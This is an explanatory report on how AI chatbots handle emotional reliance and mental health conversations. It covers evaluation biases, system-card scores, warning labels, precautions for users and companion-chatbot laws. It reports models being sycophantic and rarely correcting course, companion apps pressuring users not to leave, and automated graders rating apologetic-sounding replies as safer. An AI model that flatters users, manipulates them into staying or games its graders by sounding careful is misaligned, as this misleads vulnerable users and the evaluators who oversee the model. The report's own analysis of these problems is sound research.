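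OpenAI's test probably exaggerates the improvement, because the company built it around conversations that its existing models handled badly. Suppose an old model and a new one each reply badly to 10% of messages, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the developer tests both on the messages the old model got wrong, the old one fails every time and the new one only 10% of the time, although neither is better overall. OpenAI's test is less extreme, since the August model passed about half of it, but the same bias could favour the newer version.

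Other evidence suggests that the improvement was real but smaller. OpenAI reported an overall drop of 65% to 80%, depending on the topic, in replies that fell short of its standards. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. That review is useful because it didn't depend on an automated grader. Keeman and Keeman cite research in which superficial features, particularly apologetic language, shifted AI judges' choice of the safer reply by up to 98%, so a model that has learned to sound careful might be rated safer than it is.

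### What tests of single replies miss

OpenAI's original test grades only the last reply in a conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that these conversations are typically very long and include bad replies from older models. The test can therefore show whether a model responds well after earlier bad replies, but not whether it would have started giving bad replies on its own.

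In a newer version, a simulated user responds to what the model writes, and the score is the share of all the model's replies that break no rules. The table's results for the faster "Instant" models come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), and its results for models that reason before answering come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Scores within a column are easier to compare than scores across columns.

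| Version | Instant model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.976 | 0.857 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.992 | 0.953 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.995 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 0.985 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.963 | 0.915 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.953 |

Progress has been uneven. Both kinds of model did worse with GPT-5.5, although the Instant model's drop was not statistically significant and OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried that model with real users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, while the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did not differ significantly from their predecessors.

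A score of 0.953 means that 4.7% of replies broke the rules. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one in a conversation with 20 replies would be

1 − 0.953²⁰ ≈ 62%.

Failures probably cluster, so fewer conversations would contain any, but some would contain several. The conversations are also deliberately difficult, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

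Scores from different system cards are hard to compare even for the same model. The August 2025 model scored 0.507 on emotional reliance in the October addendum and 0.688 in the November one. Test results can also differ from results in real use. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the November test (0.785, compared with 0.812), but OpenAI found with high statistical confidence that it did better with real users. Both results could be right if the model handled ordinary conversations better and extreme ones worse.

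An average score can also hide a failure at the worst moment. In one of Keeman and Keeman's scripted conversations, a minor discloses self-harm in the early messages. GPT-4o scored only 3.6 out of 10 for recognising a crisis in those messages, far below its average across all scenarios. GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8 in the same conversation.

Other developers have found similar problems. In *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025), Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to almost 99% of single messages showing a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer test conversations. When Anthropic had its models continue conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37% of the time. Anthropic attributed the difference partly to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy.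 Developers might reduce this trade-off by training models on examples of warm disagreement.

All of these tests examine the model rather than the user. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a medical study in which models identified relevant conditions well on their own, but members of the public who used them did no better than people using their ordinary resources. Similarly, a chatbot could avoid every forbidden phrase and a user could still come to confide only in it. OpenAI already compares versions of ChatGPT on real users, so it could ask a random sample of them, with their consent, how much they rely on it and how much contact they have with other people a few months later.

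### Labels and warnings

Telling people that a message came from an AI doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI wrote it, told others that a human expert did, and gave the rest no label. The arguments moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone believed the labels. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that a source label lowered people's trust in advice that agreed with them without reducing its influence.

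Labeling a message as written by a chatbot helps someone who thinks they are talking to a person, but it doesn't help the reader see what is wrong with the argument. The student already knew that she was using a chatbot, but she needed to know that its answer was based only on her side of the story.

General warnings about mistakes have a similar weakness, because a warning that appears above every answer can't help anyone tell which answers to doubt. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of specific false claims.

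More specific information seems to work better. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study of three kinds of task, in which descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people find its errors and rely on it more appropriately. When a user asks about another person's motives, a companion app could similarly show a note that the chatbot can't know those motives. Nobody appears to have tested such a note on personal advice.

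Marking the uncertain parts of an answer is another option, but it may only make people more cautious about everything. Bo and colleagues compared three interventions among 400 people answering logic questions from a law school admission test and estimating numbers from images. Participants gave an answer, saw advice from a language model, and answered again. The advice carried a disclaimer, had its uncertain parts highlighted, or implied the answer without stating it. The interventions reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally didn't help people tell it from good advice. In some cases, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

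Suppose someone receives ten pieces of advice, six good and four bad, and normally follows them all. If extra effort makes them reject half of each kind, they avoid two mistakes but miss three good pieces of advice. The extra effort has reduced their reliance without improving their judgement.

Friction may be more useful against emotional reliance, where the aim might be to use the chatbot less often. A short delay before a companion app opens could give the student time to think of ringing someone. It could also annoy her, or stop her from getting help on a bad night. A trial would need to measure both effects, and satisfaction ratings wouldn't be enough. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people enjoyed searching with a language model more than with ordinary search, even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

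### Reminders to take a break or talk to someone

Break reminders are triggered by the length of a conversation, which is a poor guide to dependence. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, young adults who felt dependent on chatbots used them more often than those who didn't, but not for longer at a time. A reminder after three hours would never reach someone who opens a chatbot fifteen times a day for five minutes each time. It might help a user who loses track of time late at night, when the main harm is lost sleep.

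Many people who confide in chatbots already know they aren't human and find comfort in them anyway, so reminding them may not help. Reminders could still help users who have become confused or delusional, but they could also hurt someone who is painfully aware that no person is available. Without a trial, it is hard to know which effect is more common.

Encouraging people to contact someone is a more direct response to chatbots displacing human contact. OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra to encourage teenagers who seem to need support to turn to parents, teachers, counsellors or other trusted people. Having several options matters because a parent may be the cause of the problem. For users of any age, the model should not encourage relationships that are exclusive or create dependency.

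A useful prompt would probably be specific. If the student has mentioned a flatmate she likes, the chatbot could suggest breakfast with the flatmate and help with the invitation. Advice to "reach out to someone" gives her less to act on and might make her feel dismissed. This is also an inference, since no experiment appears to have tested which kind of prompt leads more users to make contact.

Companion apps could let users say goodbye without pressuring them to stay. One of the six apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested already did this. Users who wanted to continue would still have the same support.

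### What users can do

Users can take precautions without waiting for companies to change their products. The table separates precautions that researchers have tested from those only inferred from other findings.

| Precaution | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone a decision until rested | Inferred | Sleepless people gave more weight to a mediocre human adviser |
| Ask for the opposing case | Partly tested | Chatbots that disagreed made people less certain of their political views |
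| Check one claim outside the chat | Partly tested | Links to sources reduced agreement with wrong quiz answers |
| Use the chatbot to prepare for a conversation | Tested | People became more likely to have a difficult conversation |
| Stop using AI for two weeks | Tested | People became slightly less lonely |

Postponing a decision that can wait does little harm. A student could read the chatbot's answer at two in the morning and decide after breakfast whether to send her friend an angry message. By then she would be less tired, and her friend might have replied. This advice doesn't apply in an emergency. Someone who feels suicidal should contact a crisis line or another person immediately.

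Asking a chatbot for the opposing case can bring up possibilities that an agreeing reply left out, such as that the friend is ill. It works best if the user doesn't reveal which answer they want. The student could start a new chat and ask for several reasons why someone might not answer three messages, and how to tell them apart. The reply is useful because it gives her possibilities to check, but a persuasive counterargument isn't evidence that she was wrong, since a chatbot can also argue well for a false conclusion.

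Users need information from outside the chat to settle the question. For a factual claim, that could mean opening a reliable source and checking that it supports the answer. For the student, it means asking her friend. Liu and colleagues' study of planted errors suggested that asking the same chatbot a follow-up question may not be enough. Reading with accuracy in mind may also help, though the evidence for this concerns advertising claims rather than personal advice.

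The best-tested steps have limits too. Preparing for a conversation helps only if the user then has it, and rehearsing indefinitely could become another way to avoid it. The people who took the two-week break used AI mostly for work and were willing to stop. Someone who relies on a chatbot every night might do better to arrange other support first and cut down gradually, although nobody appears to have tested that.

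### Laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025, and the final rules may differ. The table compares the main requirements.

| | New York | California | China (2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders | Tell all users that the companion isn't human, at the start and every three hours of continued use | Tell users that it is an AI if they could reasonably take it for a person | Tell users that it is an AI, and suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use |
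| Minors | No separate rules | Every three hours, remind known minors to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human; limit sexual content | Require a guardian's consent for emotional companionship and offer a special mode for minors |
| Dependence | No direct rule | No direct rule | Assess users' dependence and step in when it is severe; don't aim to replace social contact or induce addiction |

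Both American laws also require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. This is probably their most valuable requirement, because it applies when someone is in danger. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In California, people harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

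The American laws do little about emotional reliance. Their reminders depend on how long a conversation lasts and repeat something most users know. California legislators removed an earlier provision against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged, which would have targeted the habit more directly. The Chinese draft comes closer to addressing how reliance develops. It would also require an easy way to leave and forbid services from using continued interaction to stop users from leaving, a practice similar to the tactics De Freitas and colleagues documented.

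Companies may also be liable under ordinary law. Blanchard and colleagues cite a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its website's chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site. A small disclaimer may therefore do little to protect either the company or the user. However, it is much easier to show that a chatbot misstated a refund policy than to prove that it caused someone's isolation.

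### Autonomy, privacy and people with few alternatives

Adults can reasonably object when a company or government decides which attachments are unhealthy. Someone may prefer a chatbot's company, understand what it is and live well. Rules against deception and pressure respect that choice better than rules against affection, because they leave users free to continue the relationship. The case for stricter limits is stronger for children. OpenAI trains Astra not to engage in romantic role-play with users it knows or predicts to be under 18, and not to present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships.

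Predicting age, however, means analysing what people write or asking them for proof, and some adults will wrongly face restrictions meant for children. Detecting dependence is more intrusive, because a system has to examine conversations that people may have started because they feared being judged. If they know they are being monitored, they may stop being candid. The system will also wrongly flag many people, because severe attachment is rare.

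The harm from wrongly flagging a user depends on how the chatbot or company responds. If the chatbot only mentions other sources of support, a user who doesn't need them can ignore the suggestion. But contacting a relative could expose a secret, and closing the account could take away the user's only confidant. A company should therefore need much stronger evidence before taking either of those steps, and users should be able to challenge them.

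Restrictions can also do harm when they work as intended. Keeman and Keeman note that Character.AI barred users under 18 in October 2025, after lawsuits over teenage suicides. The ban protects teenagers from the app's worst replies, but some may have relied on it because they had nobody else, and they could move to a less careful service. A company that removes a companion could first give notice, let users save their conversations and help them find someone to talk to. Counselling services would need enough staff to respond to these users.
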